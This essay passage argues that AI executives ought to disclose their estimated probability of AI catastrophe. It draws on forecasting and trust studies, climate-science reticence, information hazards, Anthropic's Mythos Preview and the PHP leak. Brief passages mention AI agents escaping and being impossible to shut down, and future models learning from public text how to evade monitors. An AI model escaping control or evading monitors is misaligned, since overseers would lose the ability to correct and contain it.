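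Suppose the chef in a seafood restaurant won't eat his own oysters. He has done no laboratory tests, and his hunch may be worthless as microbiology. Diners would still want to know about it before ordering, partly because he may have seen something in the kitchen and partly because they would learn what sort of man is serving the food. If he kept quiet, those who had ordered the oysters wouldn't accept the excuse that he couldn't have given them an exact probability.

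Altman's personal probability of catastrophe matters in the same way, because he decides what OpenAI builds, how long it tests, and what he tells legislators. Those decisions would need a very different defence if he thought the risk was one in twenty rather than one in a million, and the public is entitled to ask for that defence even if neither figure is scientifically sound.

An executive also can't avoid having a view of the risk. Häggström points out that whoever releases a model has in effect accepted some level of risk, whether or not anyone has calculated it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. At 2% each, 35 releases would make extinction more likely than not. An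 executive who goes ahead is acting as if the risk is below his limit, so he holds at least a rough upper bound. He may be unable to name an exact figure, but he can almost always name that bound.

A stated probability may not match what the speaker believes. People can exaggerate to look important or understate to look sensible, and a figure given to a journalist may play no part in what the company does. So it helps to look at what the speaker said when less was at stake. Alexander does this for Amodei, who in October 2013 took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of them. Amodei didn't work in the technology industry then and had no shares to promote. The debate doesn't verify his 25% estimate, but it makes it much more likely that the worry behind it is real. If Jacob Coxon is right that executives soften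 their language for the press, their public estimates understate what they believe.

An executive can reasonably use this excuse to refuse to pick 7% over 12%, and to warn that the figure is a judgment nobody can check. That narrows the duty to disclose but doesn't remove it. Altman had already told the reporter that the odds were very low, and the obvious follow-up was whether he meant something like one in fifty or one in a million. He could have answered without predicting the future, because the question is about what he thinks.

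## How an uncertain belief can be stated

Suppose Helen Tranter, the fictional head of a frontier AI company, accepts everything the sceptics say about p(doom). She agrees that nobody can check her figure and that it could be badly wrong. If a friend pressed her over dinner, she would say that the chance of AI killing most people by 2040 is somewhere between 1% and 25%, and that 8% feels about right.

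Tranter has a good reason not to go on television and say "8%" without qualification. The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), such predictions are routine in economic policy analysis. But Tranter can avoid false exactness by saying how inexact her belief is, and she has several ways of doing that.

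### Five things she could say

The simplest way to state an uncertain belief is as a range. An executive could say, "I'd put the chance that AI kills most people by 2040 between 1% and 25%. If you made me pick one figure I'd say 8%, but I wouldn't defend it against 5% or 12%." She should also give the range as odds, one in a hundred to one in four, because the public gave very different answers in percentages and in odds when the Forecasting Research Institute polled them. Both ends of the range are still judgments, so a sceptic can fairly ask why the low end isn't one in a million.

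An executive might prefer words to numbers, provided she defines them. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent of the CIA described how an undefined phrase was misunderstood. In March 1951 American intelligence called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds that meant. Kent had in mind about 65 to 35 in favour, but the official's staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

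The same thing happened, with worse consequences, before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the phrase thought readers would take it to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

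Kent's remedy was a scale on which "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%, each with a margin on either side. Tranter's 8% would be "almost certainly not" on that scale, which is a fair way to describe the chance of an invasion but a terrible way to describe the same chance of human extinction. She needs words for low probabilities, such as: "By 'a serious danger' I mean at least one chance in a hundred. I think AI is a serious danger to human survival."

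A probability word needs its definition beside it, because people interpret such words differently. In *How much better can we get*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock shows that "some chance" can mean anything from 5% to 42%, and "it's a possibility" anything from 0.1% to 45%. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found that intelligence readers broadly agreed about "probable" but disagreed about most of the other terms. Publishing a scale isn't enough to fix this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that sums up climate research, has an official meaning for "likely", but *Public understanding of climate change-related sea-level rise* reports that the public still misunderstands it. Tranter should also avoid "unlikely" and say "there is a small chance" instead. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* warns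 that such negative terms make people doubt the evidence and the scientific consensus, and recommends positive wording for the same odds.

Kent also reserved "possible", with no adjective, for important events whose likelihood nobody can estimate, so that readers would know to make contingency plans. An executive who has no idea of the odds could honestly say, "It's possible that AI will kill most people, and I can't tell you how likely."

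A conditional estimate gives more guidance about what to do. Tranter could say, "If somebody builds an AI that improves itself before anyone can check what it's aiming at, I'd say one in four. If we learn to check first, one in a hundred." If she also thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody goes ahead without checking, her overall figure is 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 1%, or about 8%. That figure combines her beliefs about the technology with a belief about what her industry will do, which a law could change. Amodei's claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk is only part of a conditional estimate, because it doesn't give the risk with or without the extra time. The format is also easy to abuse. "If we align it properly, we'll be fine" is true but uninformative, so Tranter has to say how likely she thinks each branch is.

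She could compare the risk with familiar ones: "The low end of my range is about an American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident. The high end is worse than one round of Russian roulette." This conveys only the size of the risk, since road deaths happen one at a time, mostly to people who chose to travel. Hassabis's comparisons with climate change and nuclear energy don't convey the size either.

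Finally, she could say what would change her mind. "I'd go down to about 2% if outside researchers could reliably read a model's goals from its inner workings. I'd go above 25% if another company's agents escaped, the way OpenAI's did in July, and nobody could shut them down." An executive who refuses on principle to give a percentage can still say which findings would worry or reassure her. The answer also gives the public something to check, because if one of those things happens, she has to change her view or explain why she didn't.

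Hedging has a legal use too, since American securities law gives honestly held opinions some protection.

### When the uncertainty affects the decision

If a regulator will license a new system only when the chance of catastrophe is below 0.01%, Tranter's low estimate of 1% is 100 times the limit, and her high estimate of 25% is 2,500 times. Her uncertainty is huge, but it makes no difference to the decision. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* gives a similar example about a benefit. A patient with chronic pain who hears that a drug has between a 10% and a 70% chance of helping may be quite certain of wanting it.

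If Tranter told this regulator that her estimate was too uncertain to share, she would be withholding the one part that isn't in doubt, which is that she thinks the risk is over the limit.

Suppose a rival's range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. His low end is ten times under the limit and his high end is a hundred times over it, so this time the uncertainty matters, and the regulator needs to know how much weight he puts on each end. If he thinks they are equally likely, the average is about 0.5%, or fifty times the limit. If he is 90% confident in the low figure, the average is about 0.1%, or ten times the limit. He has to be more than 99% confident in the low figure before the average falls under the limit. A regulator needn't use the average, but any rule that gives real weight to the high end will give much the same result. Testing could be worth a long delay here, because a result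 that ruled out the high end would change the answer.

Whether a range settles a decision depends as much on the decision-maker's limit as on the range. Scott Aaronson's limit of 2% falls inside Tranter's range of 1–25%, so her range settles the question for the regulator but leaves it open for Aaronson. Tranter can't know in advance whose decision her uncertainty will affect, so she isn't in a position to judge for other people that her belief is too uncertain to be useful.

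### What coarse words lose

Intelligence agencies have long defended vague language by arguing that world politics can't be forecast more precisely. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a given date. The forecasts came from a series of tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The researchers replaced each percentage with the midpoint of the category a vaguer speaker would have used, then calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

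| Categories | Example | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "we judge that" it will or won't happen | 31% worse | 562% worse |
| 3 | low, moderate or high confidence | 12% worse | 236% worse |
| 7 | "remote" to "almost certain" | 2% worse | 40% worse |

The superforecasters' losses look so large partly because their scores were already close to perfect. Still, the best forecasters lost the most accuracy when their forecasts were made less precise.

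This is good evidence against writing "we judge that" and weaker evidence for giving a figure as precise as Tranter's 8%. The average forecast came 76 days before the question closed, and the data don't show that people can tell 8% from 12% for events decades away. Ordinary forecasters also gained least from precision at the low end of the scale, where most estimates of catastrophe fall. Rounding all forecasts below about 15% to 7% slightly improved the typical score, and only superforecasters clearly did worse. An executive can fairly say that she can't tell 3% from 9%.

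A seven-step scale would still be a bad choice for her, because its bottom category includes both 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 8. Grouping those together hardly affects an accuracy score over a few hundred political questions, but the difference between them is exactly what the regulator wants to know.

### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Some executives may fear that giving a range will make them look incompetent. This fear is common among scientists, doctors and journalists, and *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested it in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read short texts containing a figure, for example that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and others read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could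 be somewhat higher or lower".

Across the four experiments, the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and the range lowered it by 0.15, a small one. The vague sentence lowered trust in the people behind the number by 0.21, while the range hardly lowered it at all. In one experiment that compared several formats, a range with a central figure did better than a range alone, which is a reason for Tranter to keep her 8% in the sentence. The team then ran a version on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers, and adding a range to the unemployment rate had no detectable effect on trust.

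Unemployment is very different from extinction, and AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* notes that the study didn't look at people stating probabilities for their beliefs. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, came somewhat closer by studying COVID-19. They surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries about how many older patients would need hospital care. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no detectable effect on trust in its source, while a vague caveat lowered trust in both by more. They then gave 2,309 people in the UK either that week's average daily deaths or a forecast for the following week of 591 a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. The range didn't lower trust in the forecast. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*,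 pooled 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Of those studies, 23 found no effect in either direction.

The findings are mixed. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* reports a pair of trials about wearing glasses to prevent COVID-19, in which adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary lowered trust in the information in Norway and had no significant effect in the United States. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review by Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), has the worst news for Tranter. People tend to respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones, and hers is very wide. In a study of an acne drug's side effects, giving a range made the speaker less credible, except when a local doctor gave a narrow one. A drug company, which an AI executive resembles more than a local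 doctor, lost credibility even with a narrow range.

So she should expect to lose some credibility. That is a weak excuse, because people who trust her figure less after learning how uncertain it is have understood her correctly. Candour can also help preserve trust later. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a trial in which people heard a government representative talk about a vaccine, then learned that it worked less well than promised. Trust fell less among those who had heard about the uncertainty at the start.

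### Reticence among climate scientists

In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm this century. Its report stated that this range left out any acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because existing models couldn't simulate it. Many news stories still announced that the forecast had come down since the previous report.

James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, argued in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007) that scientists were understating a danger they privately took seriously. He had noticed this while testifying, when a lawyer for the car industry asked him to name glaciologists who agreed in public that the sea was likely to rise more than a metre this century. He couldn't immediately name any, although experts had told him in conversation and by email how worried they were. He suspected that scientists who urged caution found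 it easier to get funding, and recalled that the US Department of Energy had reversed a decision to fund his group after he published a paper in 1981.

Hansen gave an example of how he thought a person should speak instead. He assumed that the ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that this amount would double every decade, which comes to about 5 metres by the end of the century. He wrote that he couldn't prove the doubling time, but was confident that it gave a far better estimate than a straight line. A reader who thinks ten years is too short can use another figure and recalculate the rise.

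Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), named the habit of understating a risk "erring on the side of least drama" and looked for it in the IPCC's record. The panel's 2001 report projected a sea level rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the actual rate from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 mm. Temperatures mostly matched the projections, though the earliest report's were too high. Scientists who feared all errors equally would overestimate about as often as they underestimated, so Brysse and colleagues concluded that they particularly feared raising a false alarm. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the published report. Coxon makes a very similar charge, that senior AI people soften their words to seem sensible.

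RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, argued instead that the examples show a preference for things scientists can quantify. This may well explain the sea-level episode better. According to Brysse and colleagues, the IPCC could have used the flawed models with a warning, set several rough estimates side by side, or presented its total as a lower bound. It chose to leave the fast ice out. Whatever the motive, the result was reassuring, because most readers treat a missing item in a sum as zero.

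An executive who says only that today's models pose little risk is doing the same thing. Evan Hubinger avoided this by also giving a figure for future models.

### Hedges and headlines

The sea-level story seems to support an executive who says that hedging is pointless because the press will remove the hedges. *Too sure or not sure enough?* (Strydhorst and Landrum, 2026) says that science communication routinely omits uncertainty. Losing the hedges can also make a claim more alarming. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and a Washington Times editorial accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said that the agency wouldn't put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". The climatologist Stephen Schneider called the general problem a "double ethical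 bind", in which scientists owe people all the caveats but need simple, dramatic statements to get any attention.

Professionals also leave out uncertainty. *Global survey shows planners use widely varying sea-level rise projections* found that 76 of the 143 coastal planners who used a standard format planned around a single figure for sea-level rise.

Some hedges survive. NDTV put Jack Clark's "non-zero chance" in its headline, and the BBC experiment fitted a range into the opening paragraph of a news story. The hedges that get lost tend to be those in a separate sentence, so Tranter should build hers into the claim. She should also assume that most people will hear only one number, and decide which number she wants that to be. The top of her range is a poor choice because it is the part most likely to change. *Perspective on Regional Sea-level Change and Coastal Impacts* reports that high-end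 projections of sea level moved by a metre or more over 11 years, confusing the people who had to use them, while the middle estimates stayed fairly steady.

The bottom of the executive's range is safer to state. "At least one in a hundred, and I think probably more" remains true if an editor cuts the second half, and one in a hundred is still a hundred times the regulator's limit. But the bottom alone would not be enough for someone like Aaronson, whose limit lies inside her range, so she would need to give the full range whenever she had more than one sentence.

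## Information hazards: dangerous detail and overall judgments

Helen Tranter, the fictional chief executive, is now ready to give her range on television. Her head of security doesn't mind how wide the range is, but he asks her not to give it. He says terrorists and hostile governments also watch television, and he thinks a company that talks about how AI could cause a catastrophe gives them ideas.

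The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. His paper, *Information Hazards*, catalogues these risks and deliberately doesn't weigh them against the benefits of openness, so an executive can't justify silence just by citing it. She has to show how a particular sentence could lead to a particular harm.

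### Four routes to harm

Information can do harm most directly through what Bostrom calls a data hazard, in which someone publishes the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint for a thermonuclear bomb and someone else uses it. A statement such as "I think there is a 15% chance of catastrophe" contains no data of this kind.

An idea can be hazardous even without details. The bare idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a capable physicist needs, and once someone proves that such a bomb works, other countries know their effort won't be wasted. The 15% sentence contains the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe, but that idea is old (Amodei was debating it in public in 2013) and nobody can build anything from it.

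Attention hazards are easier to miss because they apply even to facts that anyone can look up. There are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker has to search for the effective ones. Bostrom warns that if experts constantly discuss defending against viruses, an attacker may infer that viruses are more promising than explosives. The 15% sentence doesn't help with that search. Adding "mostly from engineered pandemics" helps slightly, though an attacker who reads the news will already have seen the suggestion.

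Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the secret is valuable. His example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in July, when Altman wouldn't give a reporter a number and his refusal became the headline.

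In a signalling hazard, the harm comes from what a statement reveals about the speaker. Bostrom's example is the serious academic who avoids a subject because cranks like it. An executive may also fear looking like a crank, but that harm falls on the executive and is small compared with the loss of other people's lives. If Tranter had been saying 8% for two years and then suddenly said 30%, rival companies would guess that her researchers had seen something alarming in an unreleased model, and might go looking for it. This is the only way a bare number could reveal a secret. The public would also have the most reason to want the number then, because she would have nearly quadrupled her estimate of the chance that her industry kills them.

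(Fear might count as a harm of disclosure too, but that depends on how the public takes the news.)

### A ladder of disclosure

The security chief's objection sounds plausible partly because "talking about the risk" could mean anything from giving a probability to publishing a recipe, so it helps to distinguish the levels of detail in between.

| Rung | Example | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
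| Overall judgment | "I think there is a 15% chance of catastrophe." | Nothing |
| Broad kind of threat | "I worry most about attacks on the software that runs hospitals and power grids." | Very little |
| Failed safeguard | "Our filter for hacking requests misses one in fifty." | A reason to keep trying, and far more if the speaker says which requests get through |
| Capability result | "Our model broke into nine of our ten test networks." | Proof that it can be done, and that this model is worth stealing |
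| Working method | Code that breaks into a named program | An attack |

Serious harm usually begins at the third rung, and only for some safeguards. People can exploit the gaps in a filter because it protects against people, but other safeguards are meant to protect against the AI itself. When Evan Hubinger disclosed that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, he described a gap about as important as any in the industry, but terrorists could not use the information. However, future models learn from public text, so a detailed account of how a company monitors its AI systems and what the monitors miss could teach those models how to avoid being caught. A company can reasonably withhold the details of what its monitors miss and still admit that they miss some things.

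AI companies publish capability results whenever they launch a model, usually in a chart, even though those results carry an idea hazard. They can hardly cite that hazard as a reason for withholding results only when the results are frightening.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

The fear that the Manhattan Project might set fire to the atmosphere began in Berkeley in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might make the nitrogen in the air fuse. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) includes an account by Hans Bethe, who was there. J. Robert Oppenheimer "got quite excited" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculations and found the danger "incredibly unlikely".

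American physicists couldn't have told the public in 1942 that "there is a tiny chance that our bomb will burn the atmosphere," because Germany would have learned that the United States had a bomb project and that its physicists took it seriously. So an overall judgment can be an information hazard when the technology's existence is secret. AI's existence is not secret, since its makers advertise it.

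The physicists could state their conclusion publicly after the war, but the full calculation stayed secret for decades. Time reported that Bethe told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee it seemed "extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the atmosphere or the sea. He also published an article on the question in March 1946, eight months after the first bomb test. Teller, Emil Konopinski and C. Marvin set out the full calculation in a report. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel 1975), a letter from the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, dates the report to August 1946 and its declassification to February 1973, nearly 27 years after Bethe's article.

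The report's central finding, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, is that air hot enough to fuse always loses energy as radiation faster than fusion can supply it. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan printed, says that at the most dangerous temperature the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. The three physicists found this margin a bit uncomfortable, though no bomb they had in mind could get the air that hot. They also discussed the heat of a hydrogen bomb, which nobody had yet built, and that is probably why the report was kept secret.

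This case shows that a government can publish a conclusion without the physics behind it. But the conclusion was reassuring, so the case doesn't show whether the same government would have published a frightening one.

Compton first gave the public a number in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him for The American Weekly. He said it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. According to Horgan, Compton said he approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, citing the same article, reports that he required a chance below three in one million, which is nine times as high. Bethe thought Compton was still worried only because he hadn't seen the better calculations.

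The number didn't help any enemy, but it misled people. In 1975 H. C. Dudley, another physicist, cited the interview in an article called "The Ultimate Catastrophe", and Bethe had to explain again that there was "no chance whatever". Livermore reran the calculation with a hypothetical 375-megaton explosion. The burning air released less than 2.5% of the explosion's energy before it went out, and Batzel called ignition "completely impossible". A bad number about the end of the world may circulate for decades, which is a reason for executives to publish their reasoning along with the number wherever the reasoning is safe to publish.

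### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it didn't plan to make it generally available. The company wrote in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, that this ability would soon spread, and that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It gave the model to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools.

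*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post published the same day, gave more detail. Anthropic's previous best model had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The post also explained the method for a few flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system that let an attacker crash machines remotely and that OpenBSD's maintainers had already fixed. The team withheld details of the flaws that were still unpatched, which made up over 99% of those the model had found.

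Withholding the details meant that readers had to take Anthropic's word for most of its claims. Carlini and colleagues admitted this and, as a partial remedy, printed cryptographic hashes for a number of the secret flaws. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the string, but once the document is public, anyone can recompute the string to check that the text hasn't changed. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people who could fix it. The method proves only that Anthropic had written the documents by April, so readers still had to wait to judge their quality. Other companies could do the same with safety findings, publishing their judgment and the hash immediately and the finding later.

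Announcing that a product is too dangerous to sell also advertises it, so candour may not have been Anthropic's only motive. The announcement carried an idea hazard, since it revealed to criminal gangs and intelligence agencies that a model could do this. Anthropic went ahead because it expected others to develop the same capability soon, and defenders needed time to prepare. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations to the project.

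Anthropic thus published a grave judgment, the type of threat involved and a set of capability results, while withholding the dangerous details. Any executive who says that speaking frankly about danger would give people the means to cause harm has to explain why they couldn't do the same.

### The PHP flaws

PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites, is a harder case. Whittaker (2026) recounts in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that researchers found several bugs in it in 2024, but nobody fixed them because the researchers saw no way to exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with some help from AI, built working attacks. PHP's security team opened a confidential file on 27 August and planned to publish a fix on 22 October.

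The secret leaked two days early. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, describes an anonymous forum post, then screenshots on social media, then public confirmation by another security firm, watchTowr. PHP moved the release up by a day.

*Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the forum post gave the flaws' reference numbers, their severity, the rough range of affected versions and the fact that an attacker could take over a server. The post did not explain how to exploit the flaws, but Poireault notes that even this much information can lead attackers to an exploit. PHP's source code is public, and someone who knows it contains a catastrophic flaw will search it much harder than someone who only suspects one.

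Carlini and colleagues' costs give an idea of how much money such a hint could save an attacker. They found the OpenBSD flaw by running Mythos Preview about a thousand times, telling each copy to concentrate on a different file, for a total of under $20,000. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. A tip naming the right file might therefore have made the search up to 400 times cheaper. Naming only the program would help less, but it would still save an attacker from paying to search other programs.

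The leak seems to have done less damage than people feared. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, three days before the leak, so someone had probably heard about the flaws or found them independently. Mass activity began only after the patch came out, which is common, because a patch shows attackers what was broken. In late October the security analyst Adrian Sanabria knew of attacks on decoy servers but of no breaches, and found that none of the public attack programs worked. Sanabria attributed this to luck, because the flaws were very hard to exploit. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reports that some website owners shut their sites as a precaution. By December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the industry had overreacted.

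The rumours also hurt the defenders. Daubois says the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the rest, and that the most repeated advice, to switch off a setting, applied to only one of the two flaws. The European Union's and Britain's cybersecurity agencies did better by giving a grave judgment and instructions without technical detail. They told organisations to get ready to install the fix immediately, and the EU's agency added that those who couldn't should consider disconnecting exposed applications until they could.

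Before the leak, though, even that warning would have been a mistake, because the bare statement that PHP had a critical flaw would have helped attackers. It would have helped them because the target was so small. An attacker who hears "there is a critical flaw in PHP" learns where to look, but he learns nothing useful from "the world's software is full of critical flaws", even though that is a graver claim. An executive's p(doom) is much more like the second statement.

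The PHP team also had a set date for ending its silence, and the people who could fix the problem knew about it all along. These conditions delayed the duty to disclose by about eight weeks. Nobody has scheduled a fix for the risk of AI catastrophe, so an executive who waits for one before mentioning the danger may never mention it.

### Whether a warning speeds up the race

The best argument for keeping quiet about the overall judgment is that stating it could set off an arms race, even if it gives terrorists no technical detail they could use. Suppose the head of a leading AI company says there is a 15% chance that AI kills everyone. Officials in several capitals can't assess the figure, but they infer that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. They conclude that it could decide a war and that they mustn't let a rival get it first, so they spend heavily on their own programmes. Their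 rivals do the same, everybody cuts safety testing to keep up, and the chance of catastrophe rises.

The atomic bomb project is a partial precedent. Nautilus reports that Compton and Oppenheimer feared a German bomb, so they felt they had to press ahead with their own while they tried to quantify the risk of igniting the air. Bostrom describes how such a race can feed itself. If a country can't keep secrets more than about one generation ahead of its enemy, inventing faster doesn't lengthen its lead, and both sides just reach more destructive weapons sooner.

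But Bostrom's mechanism depends on inventions leaking, and a chief executive's opinion of an invention is not itself an invention. AI companies have also already given governments reasons to race. Anthropic wrote in April that Mythos Preview's hacking ability was another reason why the US and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. That is a very clear invitation to race, and every boast about a new model's abilities is a weaker one. A company that keeps boasting but drops the warning still tells the world that AI is powerful, and leaves out only the part that might make a government hesitate.

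The argument depends on whether officials who hear the warning conclude that AI is powerful or that it is uncontrollable. A weapon is less attractive if it may harm its owner. Some governments would slow down, some would decide that they could build it more carefully than their enemies, and some would suspect a trick to make them fall behind. Nobody knows how many would respond in each way, so the argument isn't foolish. But agreements to slow down also depend on warnings. Amodei's plan for slowing down needs other companies and governments to join in, and they are unlikely to accept limits if the people building the technology won't talk about the danger.

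Silence can also drive a race. If Jacob Coxon is right that researchers carry on because they expect a rival to move faster, then each company that hides its fear makes the others think it is more eager to continue than it is. Bostrom discusses social fictions that survive only because nobody says aloud what everybody knows, and he classes publicly acknowledging the truth as a hazard. Among frightened AI companies, that acknowledgement would more likely be a relief.

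An executive could use the race argument sincerely if he were equally quiet about what his models can do. Among leaders with statements on record, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek may come closest, though he may only be following orders. For an executive who advertises what his models can do, the argument is a rationalization unless he can show that a warning would add something to the race that the advertising doesn't. He can also reduce any such effect by saying that the winning country would face the same danger.

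### Telling governments in confidence

Information hazards are a good reason to withhold working methods for causing harm, unrepaired flaws in named products, and gaps in safeguards that an attacker could use. Where a repair is possible, this reason applies only until the repair is made. Information hazards don't justify withholding a probability estimate, the general kind of threat, or an admission that nobody knows how to control a future system.

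An executive who can't publish something can still tell a government privately. Anthropic was in talks with US officials about Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities when it announced the model. Officials can check a finding, get a second opinion, and press for a repair without teaching anyone to exploit the problem. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked a group outside the original team, under the physicist Gregory Breit, to redo the ignition calculation from first principles. According to Wellerstein, they found some better methods and reached essentially the same conclusion. The public learned nothing of this review at the time.

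Private briefings work much less well as a substitute for stating the overall judgment in public. They don't answer the race argument, because they bring the news that AI is decisive to the people who run arms races and leave out the voters who might object. A briefing in Washington also does nothing for people in India, who would die in the same catastrophe. Compton learned through a confidential channel that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and by his own account he then decided what chance of ending the world was tolerable. Hardly anyone else knew he was making that decision.

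Secrets also leak. The PHP secret was held by people who protect secrets for a living, and it still leaked in several places on the same day. If a private estimate of 15% leaked that way, the public would hear it from an anonymous account, probably garbled, along with the news that the company had been hiding it. An executive who briefs officials can avoid that by saying publicly that she has briefed them and how worried she was at the time.

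## Whether warnings cause public panic

Some people think that avoiding public fear is enough reason to prefer private briefings. Jensen Huang objected to predictions of catastrophe partly because he thought they might scare young people out of going to college. President Trump used the same excuse in 2020. That February he told the journalist Bob Woodward, on tape, that the new coronavirus was deadlier than a bad flu, and a few weeks later he told the public that it would disappear. In March he told Woodward that he had always wanted to play it down, because "I don't want to create a panic".

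Anyone who keeps quiet to avoid causing panic assumes that a warning will frighten people, that frightened people will panic, and that their panic will do more harm than their ignorance would have. The first claim is often true. Sociologists have been testing the second since the 1950s and mostly reject it.

### What counts as panic

In everyday speech, "panic" can mean anything from losing sleep to joining a stampede. Disaster researchers use it to mean fleeing or grabbing things without regard for others. Enrico Quarantelli, who helped found the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University, defined it in 1954 as acute fear and a loss of self-control, followed by flight that is neither social nor rational. By this definition, a man who climbs over other people to escape a burning building is panicking, but a woman who runs out carrying her child is not, even if she is terrified.

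Quarantelli thought people panic only under unusual conditions, when they believe that the way out is closing, that they are powerless to stop it, and that nobody around them will help. They don't generally panic when they know there is no way out, which is why miners behind a rockfall and sailors in a sunken submarine tend to wait.

The centre's researchers studied hundreds of disasters and hardly ever saw panic. Rutgers sociologist Lee Clarke summed up fifty years of this work in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002) and named the rarity of panic as one of its strongest findings. After a 1977 fire killed 165 people at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, newspapers blamed panic, but Norris Johnson read the survivors' statements and found much more helping than shoving. On 11 September 2001, about 17,400 people were in the twin towers when the first plane hit. Federal investigators later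 estimated that 99% of those below the floors the planes struck got out. Many of them went down crowded stairs, and strangers helped the injured.

Most of this evidence comes from survivors, who may remember their own behaviour as better than it was. Defining panic narrowly also makes it seem rarer, because it leaves out other behaviour that an official might reasonably fear. In March 2020, British shoppers stripped the shelves of toilet paper and pasta. Although this looked like grabbing without regard for others, economists at the Institute for Fiscal Studies examined purchase records and found that few people had bought enormous quantities. Many households had each bought a bit more than usual. These purchases were fairly sensible individually, but together they emptied the shelves.

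### Warnings that people ignore, and one they didn't

Officials who delay a warning for fear of panic have usually misjudged the public, which is more likely to underreact. Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen reviewed the research on emergency warnings for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 1990. They described a process in which people have to hear a warning, understand it, believe it, decide that it applies to them, and work out what to do, checking with friends and neighbours along the way. The process can fail at any stage, and when it does, people usually carry on as normal. Mileti and Sorensen treated panic as a myth that leads officials to warn too late and say too little. They also thought that a false alarm needn't make later warnings less effective, provided somebody explains what went wrong.

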